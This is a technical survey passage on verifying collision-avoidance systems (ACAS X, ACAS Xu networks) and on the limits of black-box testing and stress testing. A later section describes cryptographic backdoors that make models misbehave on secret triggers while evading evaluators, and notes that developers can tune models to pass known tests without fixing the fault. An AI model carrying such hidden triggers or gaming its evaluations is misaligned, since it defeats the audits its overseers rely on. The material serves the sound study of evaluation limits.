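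In one counterexample with no pilot delay, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart, head-on, and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the ownship is climbing at the same rate. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft pass through the same height after 12 seconds, still 1,840 feet apart. When they meet horizontally, after 22 seconds, the ownship is about 1,000 feet above the intruder.

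The table's advisory is "do not climb". The ownship slows its climb at a quarter of gravity and levels off about 155 feet above its starting height, while the intruder keeps descending towards it. After 21 seconds they are at the same height and only about 240 feet apart. When they pass, just over a second later, the vertical gap is about 66 feet, which is a near mid-air collision. Without the advisory, they would have passed with a comfortable gap.

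The researchers inspected the table and found that its inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing was a major cause of the behaviour, so the development team began improving the estimate. According to the 2016 paper, the ACAS X team had also found this behaviour through simulation, independently of the comparison.

### What the model leaves out

The check was possible only because of strong simplifications:

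- Neither aircraft turns, and the intruder never changes its vertical speed. Real pilots often level off.
- The system knows every position and speed exactly, although real sensors are noisy.
- There is one intruder, without a collision avoidance system of its own. Two equipped aircraft coordinate so that one goes up while the other goes down.
- The comparison uses the table without the online scores. Including those would have made an already large calculation several orders of magnitude larger.
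- The check covers grid points only, and ACAS X interpolates between them. Suppose advisory A scores 10 at one point and 0 at the next, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 at both. Halfway between, A and B score 5 and C wins, although it is not the best choice at either point.

Because of the last two simplifications, passing at every grid point would still not prove a table safe in flight. Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. The ACAS X developers also relied on simulation and flight tests. Katz and colleagues report 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft during development of the airliner version.

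The simplified delivery robot allowed everything that the full model allowed, so a proof about it also held for the full model. This flight model adds pilots who accelerate the wrong way for three seconds, which can produce false alarms, but it also omits turning intruders and sensor noise, which can hide real failures.

### False alarms and later advisories

The largest source of false alarms was the requirement that each advisory be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice within seconds, and its designers intend it to start gently. The researchers turned many of their counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, which resolved many of them with a later advisory. The designers said the check was too restrictive for their purposes.

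Some of the other counterexamples were marginal, though they count the same as direct hits in the total. In one, the intruder was 1,000 feet above the ownship and descending, and the table issued no advisory. If the ownship climbed for a second before receiving an order to descend, the intruder would just enter the puck, 99.84 feet away vertically and 484 feet horizontally.

In the 2016 paper, the researchers defined a more lenient standard, under which an advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. They calculated the highest and lowest paths the ownship could take before a second advisory took effect, then checked whether a strong follow-up from there would avoid the intruder. For a pilot who takes three seconds to respond to the first advisory and follows it for two, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to 278 million. Checking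 all the combinations of delay and acceleration took about eight days on a 480-core cluster.

In one of the remaining cases, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart in height and closing slowly. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The ownship is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest descent ACAS X can command is 2,500, which is not enough to get clear. A climb would have worked, but after seven seconds of descent it is too late to start one.

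A system can have fewer counterexamples without being safer. With a pilot who barely accelerates the wrong way, lengthening the response from zero to five seconds cut the safeable counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million. But the number of unresolvable states, where nothing works, rose by about 600 million, and those states don't count against the table.

### An intruder that manoeuvres

*Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) drops the assumption that the intruder never manoeuvres. It models the encounter as a hybrid game, a hybrid system in which two players make independent decisions. The ownship chooses its acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do, and the intruder may then change its own acceleration as often as it likes. The paper proves that the ownship has a winning strategy, a way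 of choosing its acceleration that avoids the puck whatever the intruder does.

For vertical manoeuvres, if the intruder can accelerate at no more than c, the ownship adds c to the acceleration it would otherwise use. Its acceleration relative to the intruder is then at least as large as it would be against a passive one, so the old safe region still applies. But the ownship must be able to accelerate that hard. If complying with an advisory ordinarily takes g/4 and the intruder can also accelerate at g/4, the ownship needs g/2. The guarantee is also weaker, because the earlier proofs covered every way a pilot could comply with an advisory, while this one shows only that a safe response exists.

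In a separate model, the intruder can vary the horizontal closing speed but can't turn round and chase the ownship. The proofs needed a lot of human work. The simplest took 163 hand-written steps, which KeYmaera X, the prover's successor, checked in 18 seconds. The proof that combined later advisories with a vertically manoeuvring intruder took 2,782 steps and 23 minutes to check.

### Neural networks in place of the table

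ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns. To save memory, researchers proposed replacing an early version of its table with 45 small neural networks, which take up about a thousandth of the space. Each network receives the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft and chooses either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

These networks are the oldest benchmark in neural-network verification, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Most of the work on them concerns open-loop properties, which describe what a network should output for a given input. One such property is that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network outputs a turn command. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) set 186 of these checks, each with a limit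 of 116 seconds. Some originally took days or never finished. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes bounds on the probability of a violation, not just whether one can occur.

A set of networks could pass every open-loop check and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because a collision results from a series of advisories and the aircraft's motion between them. Closed-loop verification checks the advisories and the motion together. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by searching backwards from collisions. They first made the system round positions, speeds and headings before passing them to a network, which left a finite number of possible inputs. They then divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, their program worked out where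 the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those states would have produced the required turn. It repeated this until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. A path that reaches that distance is a complete route from a normal start to a collision.

Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks. If the replay didn't end in a collision, they made the rounding finer and searched again, much like the replay-and-refine procedure for abstractions. They usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one failure, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path.

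These counterexamples are stronger evidence of a fault than most of those from the airliner table. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder flying straight, so a slow pilot or an unlucky manoeuvre cannot explain the failures. The result applies only to the networks for an early prototype.

Random simulation could find some of the same failures, but not the more surprising ones. In level flight, 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, 150 million encounters produced about seven collisions, none with an ownship faster than 343 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with an ownship speed of 964 feet per second. Bak and Tran also proved the system safe for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but only with rounding. The proof took 32 minutes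 and covered 3.7 million cases.

Other researchers have studied networks that give vertical advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved two demonstration systems safe within limits on how the aircraft accelerate and turn. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reused the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved. They turned the regions into a condition on each network's inputs and outputs, and checked it over the whole continuous range of inputs rather than only at grid points. A network that passes is safe for unlimited time under the model's assumptions.

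For intruders in level flight, and ignoring "clear of conflict" outputs, the networks passed when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". They failed for the other six previous advisories, with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate failure regions each. In one example, a network reversed an earlier order to climb, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. The two networks that passed also failed in some cases when the intruder was climbing or descending.

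Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, trained a much smaller network to steer an aircraft away from an intruder that tries to hit it. They divided the possible situations into 23.2 million cells and found 185,000 critical ones, where the next action decides whether the aircraft can still escape. They could prove the network safe in only 21,400 of these, and over 90% of the others contained a counterexample. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cell, so most random tests never checked the network's choices in the situations where they decide whether the aircraft can escape.

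## What is lost when the searcher can only run a simulator

Bak and Tran found their collisions by working backwards from the crash, which they could do because they had both the networks and the equations of motion. A tester with only a simulator must work forwards, and the effort required depends heavily on how much the tester can see and control during a run.

### Eight gusts of wind

Suppose a simulated drone flies a route in eight steps, and at each step the wind takes one of ten values. The drone crashes only if the wind follows one particular sequence, such as 3, 7, 1, 4, 4, 9, 0, 2. There are 10⁸, or 100 million, possible sequences.

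If the tester learns only whether the drone crashed, each safe run rules out one sequence and provides no information about the others. Trying them all takes 100 million runs, or a little over three years at one second per run.

Suppose instead that the drone tilts slightly further each time the wind continues the fatal sequence, and the tester can see this. The tester tries values for the first step until the drone tilts, keeps that value, and moves on to the second step. Each step takes at most ten runs, so the whole search takes at most 80.

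A tester who can read the program may not need to search, because the program contains the condition for the crash. The condition may be indirect, such as "the second value is four more than the first, and their product is 21". A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, works out that the first two values are 3 and 7 and finds the remaining values in the same way. One run then confirms the crash.

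A tester who sees only crashes cannot do better by choosing runs more cleverly. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis prove this in *Black Box Checking* (1999) with a machine they call a combination lock. It has n states in a row and accepts p different inputs. In each state before the last, one input moves the machine forward and every other input sends it back to the start. In the last state, it jams. Suppose a tester stops before trying every sequence of n − 1 inputs and declares that the machine never jams. The tester could be wrong, because a lock whose combination is one of the untried sequences would have given the same responses. A reliable method must therefore try at least about pⁿ⁻¹ inputs, which is 100 million for a lock with nine states and ten possible inputs.

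The problem is easy when the searcher has the machine's state diagram, because there are only 80 arrows to follow. Checking a fully written-out machine against a fully written-out property is NLOGSPACE-complete, so a computer can do it in polynomial time.

Peled and colleagues assume that the tester can always reset the machine, that the machine responds the same way every time, and that the tester knows an upper limit on its number of states. Without that limit, testing would be even harder. They also note that the lock is a pathological case. In almost all machines with randomly drawn arrows, a tester can find an error, if there is one, in polynomial time, although confirming that there is none may still take exponential time.

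### What clean runs show

In ordinary simulation testing, the conditions of each run are random. If a run fails with probability p, it is clean with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A failure with a probability of one in 1,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a 95% chance of seeing it requires 2,996 runs and a 99% chance requires 4,606. If every wind value is equally likely, the drone crashes once in 100 million runs on average, and a 95% chance of seeing the crash requires about 300 million runs, three times as many as a systematic search needs, because random runs repeat sequences.

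The formula also shows what a tester can conclude when nothing fails. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with N clean runs, set the probability of a clean result to 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. If p were any higher, N clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The delivery robot in the corridor had a failure probability of about one in five million. Its tester would need 15 million clean runs to lower the bound to that figure, and there is only a 5% chance that this many runs would all be clean.

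Corso and colleagues give a more general bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages. It is much looser here, and would require about 1.8 million clean runs instead of 3,000 to reach 0.1%. Even the tighter bound requires too many runs when failures are very rare. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) notes that a failure with a probability near one in a billion may take billions of plain runs to measure. The paper instead uses importance sampling, which makes failures more frequent and then corrects the estimate for that change.

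The 3/N bound applies only if the runs are independent, the agent stays the same throughout, and the tester recognises every violation. Most importantly, the runs must come from the distribution of conditions that matters. Suppose a self-driving car always fails in snow, and snow occurs in one simulated trip in 10,000. A tester who runs 3,000 trips has a 74% chance of seeing no failure, and would put the failure probability below 0.1%. That figure is correct for the simulated trips, but an owner who drives in snow on half of all trips would see the car fail on half of them.

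Srivastava proves a general version of this. Take two models, one safe and one unsafe, that behave identically except on certain "trigger" inputs. Triggers have a probability of at most ε in testing and at least δ in use, and L, between 0 and 1, is the extra harm the unsafe model does on a trigger. The evaluator sees m random test runs and knows nothing about the conditions of use. For at least one of the two models, any estimate of the risk in use will then have an average error of at least

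(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

With the figures for snow and L = 1, that is about nine percentage points. More runs help little until m is close to 1/ε, when the evaluator can expect to see a trigger.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) finds a similar threshold for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a test set is so small that it is expected to contain fewer than about one error, no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate. Wang's theorem is about confidence scores, so it does not limit searches for failing traces.

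### What each kind of access restores

A searcher can have several kinds of access between only running the simulator and reading its source code. The table shows how much effort it takes to find the drone's crash with each. Every row includes the abilities in the rows above it.

| Access | What the tester can now do | Cost of finding the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Bare runs, with random wind | Sample | About 300 million runs for a 95% chance |
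| Control of the wind and all other randomness | Try each sequence once, and replay any run exactly | At most 100 million runs |
| Sight of the drone's tilt after each step | Find the sequence one value at a time | At most 80 runs, or 360 steps if each run stops once the tester has seen the tilt |
| Snapshots of the simulator's state | Continue from the last correct step | At most 80 steps |
| Gradients | See which way to change each value | No further saving in this case |
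| Source code | Compute the sequence, or prove that there is none | One run, to confirm |

**Replay and branching.** A simulator usually generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that determines all the others. If the tester cannot set the seed, the same wind may cause a crash in one run and not in the next, and the tester cannot return to a promising moment. With a fixed seed, the tester can return to any moment by replaying the run from the start, which is enough for the tree search that researchers later used on aircraft collision avoidance. A snapshot of the simulator's state makes the replay unnecessary. This hardly matters in a flight of eight steps, but if the important choice comes in the last minute of an hour-long simulation, a snapshot saves 59 minutes on every attempt.

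The choice of search method depends on what the simulator allows. According to Corso and colleagues, general-purpose optimisers need only a score at the end of each run, but they have to search the whole space of disturbance sequences, which grows exponentially with the length of the run. Path-planning methods build a tree of traces and reuse the early parts. They need access to the environment's state, and most also need either exact replay or the ability to start the simulator in a chosen state, which some simulators do not offer. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which disturbances cause failures, can handle randomness that the tester does not control. Many of its algorithms need only to reset the simulator and step it forward, but they may need very many runs.

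**Gradients.** A gradient shows how much a result would change if each input changed slightly. It is no use when the result is only whether the drone crashes, because a small change in one wind value almost never turns a safe flight into a crash. It can help if the tester measures how far the drone stays from the nearest wall and this distance varies smoothly with the wind. Without gradients, the tester has to change the eight wind values one at a time and compare the results, which takes nine runs including the original. With 1,000 disturbances, it would take 1,001. If the simulator and agent support gradients, one calculation gives the effects of all 1,000 and takes about as much computation as a few runs.

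A program that can read the rules can merge equivalent wind histories. At any point in the drone's flight, all that matters about the earlier wind is whether every value so far has matched the fatal sequence. The program therefore has to consider only two states after each step, for a total of 17 including the starting state, instead of 100 million sequences. A tester who can only run the simulator cannot tell that two histories are equivalent unless the complete state is visible.

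Testers can recover some of this by learning a model from the runs. Peled and colleagues proposed a procedure in which a program builds a provisional state diagram from the system's responses and passes it to a model checker. If the model checker finds a violation, the program tries it on the real system. If the system reproduces the violation, it is real. Otherwise the diagram is wrong, and the program corrects it and continues. If the model checker finds no violation, the program tests for differences between the diagram and the system.

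*Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 77 models of real network software and embedded controllers, with 310 known violations. The procedure found 304 of them at least once in 50 repetitions, and 278 in an average repetition. In the systems simple enough to learn completely, it found violations using an average of 3% of the queries that complete learning took.

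The procedure saved few queries on the completely learned systems that satisfied at least one of their properties, where it still needed 92% as many to finish. The researchers could also stop as soon as the learned model was correct, because they had the true model to compare it with. A tester of a real black box has no true model, and cannot be sure that the learned model is correct without a strong assumption, such as a limit on the number of states.

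A searcher who can only run a simulator cannot see its hidden state, and two runs can look identical from outside while the systems are in different states. Peleska (2008) describes the "time-bomb problem", in which a system behaves properly for an unknown number of cycles and then fails, for example because a hidden counter overflows. No finite number of black-box tests can rule this out. If the simulator always responds in the same way, a tester who tried all 100 million wind sequences without a crash would have proved the drone safe for eight steps, but not for a ninth. The proof for the repaired automatic door, by contrast, covered traces of any length.

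**Probabilities of disturbances.** With any of these kinds of access, or even a formal model, the tester still doesn't know how often each disturbance occurs in the real world. If all ten wind values are equally likely, the drone's crash has a probability of one in 100 million. If the prevailing weather gives each value in the fatal sequence a probability of one half, the crash has a probability of one in 256.

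### Formal search has limits too

The drone is an easy case for a solver. If it instead crashed only when a cryptographic function of the eight wind values produced a particular output, a solver might have no better method than trying sequences one by one, even with access to that condition. It could at least evaluate the function without simulating the flight. At a million evaluations a second, trying every sequence would take under two minutes, but each extra step would multiply that time by ten.

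Complexity theory gives several general limits on formal search:

- Deciding whether a finite model satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The usual algorithms take time proportional to the number of states and exponential in the length of the formula. Most formulas are short, so the number of states is usually the bigger obstacle.
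- For hybrid systems in general, whether the system can reach an unsafe state is undecidable. No program can answer the question correctly for every such system, even if all quantities change at constant rates between events.
- Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Deciding whether such a network can produce a forbidden output for some input in a given range is NP-complete. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

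Like the combination lock, these are worst cases. They show that reading the rules doesn't guarantee a fast answer, but real systems are often much easier.

A simulator may also include details that a formal model leaves out. The billions of checks on the ACAS X table omitted the online scores and the interpolation between grid points, but a simulator that runs the actual software includes both. Peled and colleagues argue that extracting the relevant code from a large old system is probably infeasible and can introduce errors. They add that knowing a system's internals may bias the person choosing the tests. However, a simulator is still a model of the world, and it can't show failures in conditions it leaves out, such as snow.

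### When no tester could find the failure

The drone's tilt made the search easy because it gave the tester information long before the crash. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, study when an auditor can expect such help. The auditor has a list of M policies (rules for choosing actions) that all do a task about equally well, and wants to know which one an agent is following. In each query, the auditor picks a situation and learns what the agent would do in it. Suppose that in any one situation, at most b of the policies do anything unusual. The auditor can then identify the right policy after n queries with a probability of at most

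(nb + 1)/M

In one hard example, each of 1,024 policies acts unusually on just one branch, which is different for each policy. An auditor needs 921 queries to have a 90% chance of identifying the agent's policy. But having many policies is not enough to make auditing hard. An 8-by-8 grid has 3,432 shortest routes between opposite corners, and an auditor can identify the agent's route in 14 queries by asking for its next move at each square along the way.

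The word "exponentially" in the title refers to growth in the number of bits needed to name a policy, so the search effort grows only in proportion to the number of policies. The hard example is deliberately artificial, and Shihab and colleagues do not claim that agents in general resemble it. They also consider auditors who see only one randomly chosen action per query. If the chance of some action changes from 50% to 54% in one of 64 situations, such an auditor needs on the order of 40,000 samples to detect the change.

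Srivastava considers evaluators who choose each query based on earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered over the inputs as though at random, adapting does not help, because every new query has the same probability ε of hitting one. After m queries, the worst-case average error in the estimated risk is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). This bound is weak because it is never more than ε/4, and ε is already small. It also assumes that the triggers have no pattern, so it does not cover a trigger such as snow, which an evaluator could think of and test.

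Srivastava uses cryptography to get a stronger result. In this construction, the model misbehaves only when the two halves of an input match according to a secret function. Someone with a secret key can make every input in deployment match, while an evaluator without the key has almost no chance of finding a match in a practical amount of time. But the proof assumes that the evaluator cannot compute the function. An evaluator who could compute it, for instance by reading it in the source code, would find a matching pair immediately.

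Srivastava also calculates how many samples an evaluator needs with a probe, which uses a model's internal state to tell whether a trigger is present. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the trigger is present and when it is absent, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however rare the trigger was in testing. These samples must come from the conditions of use. An evaluator who had such samples and could score the model's outputs could average the scores instead, and by Hoeffding's inequality would need only 738 samples for the same accuracy and confidence.

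Source code is not always enough to find a trigger, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and hides a backdoor in it. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The company can then use its key to get any answer it wants by changing an input slightly. No efficient procedure that lacks the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even given the full code. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute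 but hard to reverse.

A customer who read the code might still notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers used in it. The result covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random weights, and it assumes that certain problems about lattices and about finding hidden patterns in random data are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues do not settle whether such a backdoor could survive the further training that most networks receive.

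Someone has to plant these backdoors. An accidental fault, such as the race condition in Remote Agent, is not hidden by cryptography, so the theorems do not show that ordinary bugs are this hard to find. The theorems do rule out any general test for certifying that a classifier from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest neutralising backdoors instead of detecting them, by averaging the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input. This works only if the user knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs.

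*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues from the record of existing evaluation methods, not from a theorem. It lists what auditors can do with each kind of access to an AI model. With queries alone, they can run test sets, write attacks by hand, borrow attacks that worked on other models, and use search methods that need no gradients. If they can also see the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, they can use those to guide the search. Full access adds gradient-based attacks, study of the model's internal workings, and further training to bring out dormant abilities. The paper cites evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors. It also warns that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

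*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests work on models of any design, and they give direct evidence about the system, which documents about its development do not. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that holds only for the inputs the auditor tries, and only if the system cannot tell that it is being tested.

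## Aircraft collision avoidance by simulation: finding the most likely failure

The proof-based study of ACAS X compared its table of scores with a simplified model of flight. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames centre and seven colleagues report testing prototypes of the complete software in simulated encounters while the system was still in development. They had a program choose how the simulated pilots flew, and looked for encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had supplied the software as a compiled file, so they could run it but could not see its internal state.

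### Why the failure has to be likely

Some collisions are always possible in the air, as on the road. Suppose two aircraft approach each other in level flight at different heights, and one suddenly dives at the other as they are about to pass. Pilots need several seconds to respond to an advisory, so no advisory could separate the aircraft in time. A designer could make the system alert earlier to guard against such a dive, but pilots would then get many more needless alerts. Whether earlier alerts are worthwhile depends on how probable the dive is.

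Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most likely path to a failure. In symbols, it chooses the disturbances x₀, x₁, …, xₙ to maximise

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

provided that the run ends in a failure. Here sₜ is the state of the simulator at step t, xₜ is what the pilots do in that step, and p comes from a model of how pilots normally fly.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. The failure that the search finds gives this bound only if it is the most likely one. The researchers warn that the search may find only a local optimum, and that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

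### Turning the goal into a reward

The search uses reinforcement learning, so the goal has to take the form of a reward. There are three cases:

- At each step before the end, the reward is log p(xₜ | sₜ), the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.
- If the run ends in a near mid-air collision, the final reward is a constant, R, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends safely, the final reward is −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest.

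Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing path with the highest total is the most likely failure. The table shows this calculation for two invented failures and one safe path, each three steps long. It uses natural logarithms, R = 0 and distances in feet.

| Path | Probability of each step | Sum of logarithms | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
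| Sudden dive, near collision | 0.5, 0.1, 0.001 | −9.90 | 0 | −9.90 |
| Gentle descent, near collision | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | −3.22 | 0 | −3.22 |
| Ordinary flight, 700 feet apart | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.32 | −700 | −700.32 |

Ordinary flight is the most probable path, but it scores far lower because of the penalty for ending without a failure. The gentle descent scores higher than the sudden dive because it is 800 times as likely. The miss distance also makes the search much faster, because the program can use it to rank safe runs that would otherwise look equally useless. For example, a run in which the aircraft pass 300 feet apart is closer to a failure than one in which they pass 700 feet apart.

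### Random seeds as moves

Monte Carlo tree search is a reinforcement-learning method that builds a tree of possible move sequences and mostly explores the promising branches. It normally needs to recognise when it has returned to a state. The search could not observe the state of ACAS X, so Lee and colleagues made it choose random seeds instead of disturbances.

For each simulated second, the search gives the simulator a seed. The simulator uses it to draw the pilots' next commands from the model of normal flying, moves the aircraft, and returns how likely the commands were, whether a near collision has occurred, and how close the aircraft are. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the search can identify the simulator's hidden state by the seeds used so far.

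Each iteration simulates one encounter from the beginning:

1. The program follows the tree. At each point it either reuses a seed it has tried there before or draws a new one.
2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point.
3. It completes the encounter with random seeds.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average result of every seed it used within the tree.

To choose among the old seeds, the program takes the one with the highest value of

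average result + c√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to this point, n is the number of times the program has tried this seed here, and c is a constant, which was 100 in the experiments. Suppose that after 50 visits, one seed has an average of −900 from 20 tries and another has −950 from three. The second term adds 44 to the first seed and 114 to the second, giving −856 and −836. The program picks the second seed, which has done worse so far but has had few tries.

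There are so many possible seeds that a program that drew a new one every time would hardly ever repeat one, and would collect little data on any of them. The program therefore draws a new seed at a given point only if it has tried fewer than kNᵅ seeds there, where N is the number of visits to that point. With the experiments' settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, 2,000 iterations allow about 320 different seeds for the first second, or about six tries each. The best encounter usually includes random seeds drawn after the simulation has left the search tree, so the program separately records the best complete list of seeds. Anyone with the simulator can replay the failure from that list.

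The method needs very little from the simulator, but seeds give it only crude control over the simulation. Nearby seeds such as 41 and 42 may produce opposite manoeuvres, so the search cannot take a descent that almost caused a collision and make it slightly steeper. It can only draw more samples and keep the good ones.

### Encounters between two aircraft

The starting positions and the pilots' normal behaviour came from a statistical model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar data. Katz and colleagues report that the models of that period were built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part of such a model gives the starting state of an encounter, and another gives the probability of each change from one moment to the next. These parts preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

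Both simulated aircraft carried ACAS X. Pilots began to comply exactly five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one, and until then they continued as before. The search controlled the aircraft's turns and speed throughout, and their climbs and descents whenever the pilots were not following an advisory, while everything else was fixed.

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting states that were likely to lead to trouble and ran 2,000 iterations from each, or 200,000 simulated encounters of up to 50 seconds each. The search found a near mid-air collision from 18 of the starting states. For the other 82, nobody knows whether none was possible or the search missed one.

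The researchers sorted the failures by hand. Several involved unlucky timing. In one, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft swapped heights during the five-second delay. The pilot then started climbing from below, towards the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the advice, but the second delay meant the pilot responded too late, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. The aircraft were also turning towards each other, which left less time. Most of the failures had several causes, as this one did.

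In another failure, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast. ACAS X has to estimate some of an intruder's motion from successive readings, and a fast turn quickly shortens the time left to avoid a collision. Other failures began with a pilot manoeuvring in the wrong direction before complying with the advisory. ACAS X handled most of these encounters and usually failed only if the wrong-way manoeuvre was very aggressive.

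The search also found some failures involving sudden dives and climbs that no system could handle. Although the search prefers likely paths, these may be the only failures it can reach from some starting states. Such maneuvers are even rarer in reality than in the model, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic before it issues any advisory, and the simulated pilots received no such warnings.

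The 36-second encounter has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the model. Because the pilots' commands vary continuously, this figure can be used to rank paths by likelihood, but not to estimate how often such an encounter will happen.

### How much better than random simulation

Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo simulation, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. As the time increased, tree search found near collisions from more of the 100 starting states. Plain simulation found none at any of the time limits.

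This comparison favours tree search in one respect, because both methods had to work from fixed starting states, whereas plain simulation can also draw a new starting state for every run. The paper reports that Lincoln Laboratory separately simulated about six million encounters with a later prototype and found a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000. At that rate, 200,000 random encounters would include about 35 near collisions, although those simulations may have used different sensors and pilots. The result therefore most strongly supports the claim that tree search can find out whether a given encounter could go wrong.

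### Three aircraft and a circular disagreement

The researchers had no model based on radar data for encounters between three aircraft, so they placed the aircraft evenly around a circle, all heading for the centre and due to meet after about 40 seconds. The search ran 1,000 iterations from each of 100 starting states and found near collisions from 25 of them.

One of these failures came from the way aircraft coordinate. Two equipped aircraft agree by message which one goes up, and with three aircraft, each pair makes a separate agreement. Usually one aircraft ends up above both others and one below both, while the third gets conflicting messages and stays level. But the agreements can form a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every aircraft gets conflicting messages. In the simulated encounter, all three got the same instruction, kept the same vertical rate and flew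 towards each other without gaining any separation.

The ACAS X developers already knew that pairwise coordination could fail this way, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The search rediscovered the problem without any information about how the coordination worked. In another failure, an aircraft had one neighbour below it and a second descending toward it from above. Lee and colleagues could not say whether any advice would have kept all three apart.

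### Failures that the older system avoids

Regulators deciding whether to replace TCAS also needed to know where ACAS X might do worse. The differential version of adaptive stress testing runs two simulators that are identical except that one contains ACAS X and the other TCAS. Both receive the same seed at every step, so the pilots fly identically until the two systems give different advice.

The reward at the end is the ordinary final reward for ACAS X minus that for TCAS. If R is 0, an encounter in which ACAS X has a near collision and TCAS keeps the aircraft 900 feet apart scores 0 − (−900) = 900. If both systems fail, the score is 0, and if only TCAS fails, it is negative. The logarithms of both paths' probabilities are then added as before. The combined simulator still takes seeds and returns one reward, so the tree search needs no changes.

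The search is therefore still rewarded for extra separation under TCAS after it has found a failure that occurs only under ACAS X. If distances are in feet and are not rescaled, ten more feet of separation increase the reward as much as making the paths 22,000 times as likely. As a result, the failures the search returns are not strictly the most likely ones.

Lee and colleagues ran 3,000 iterations from each of 2,700 starting states and kept the ten best paths from each. They then swapped the roles of the two systems and repeated the search.

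| Search | Paths kept | Failing paths | Starting states they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

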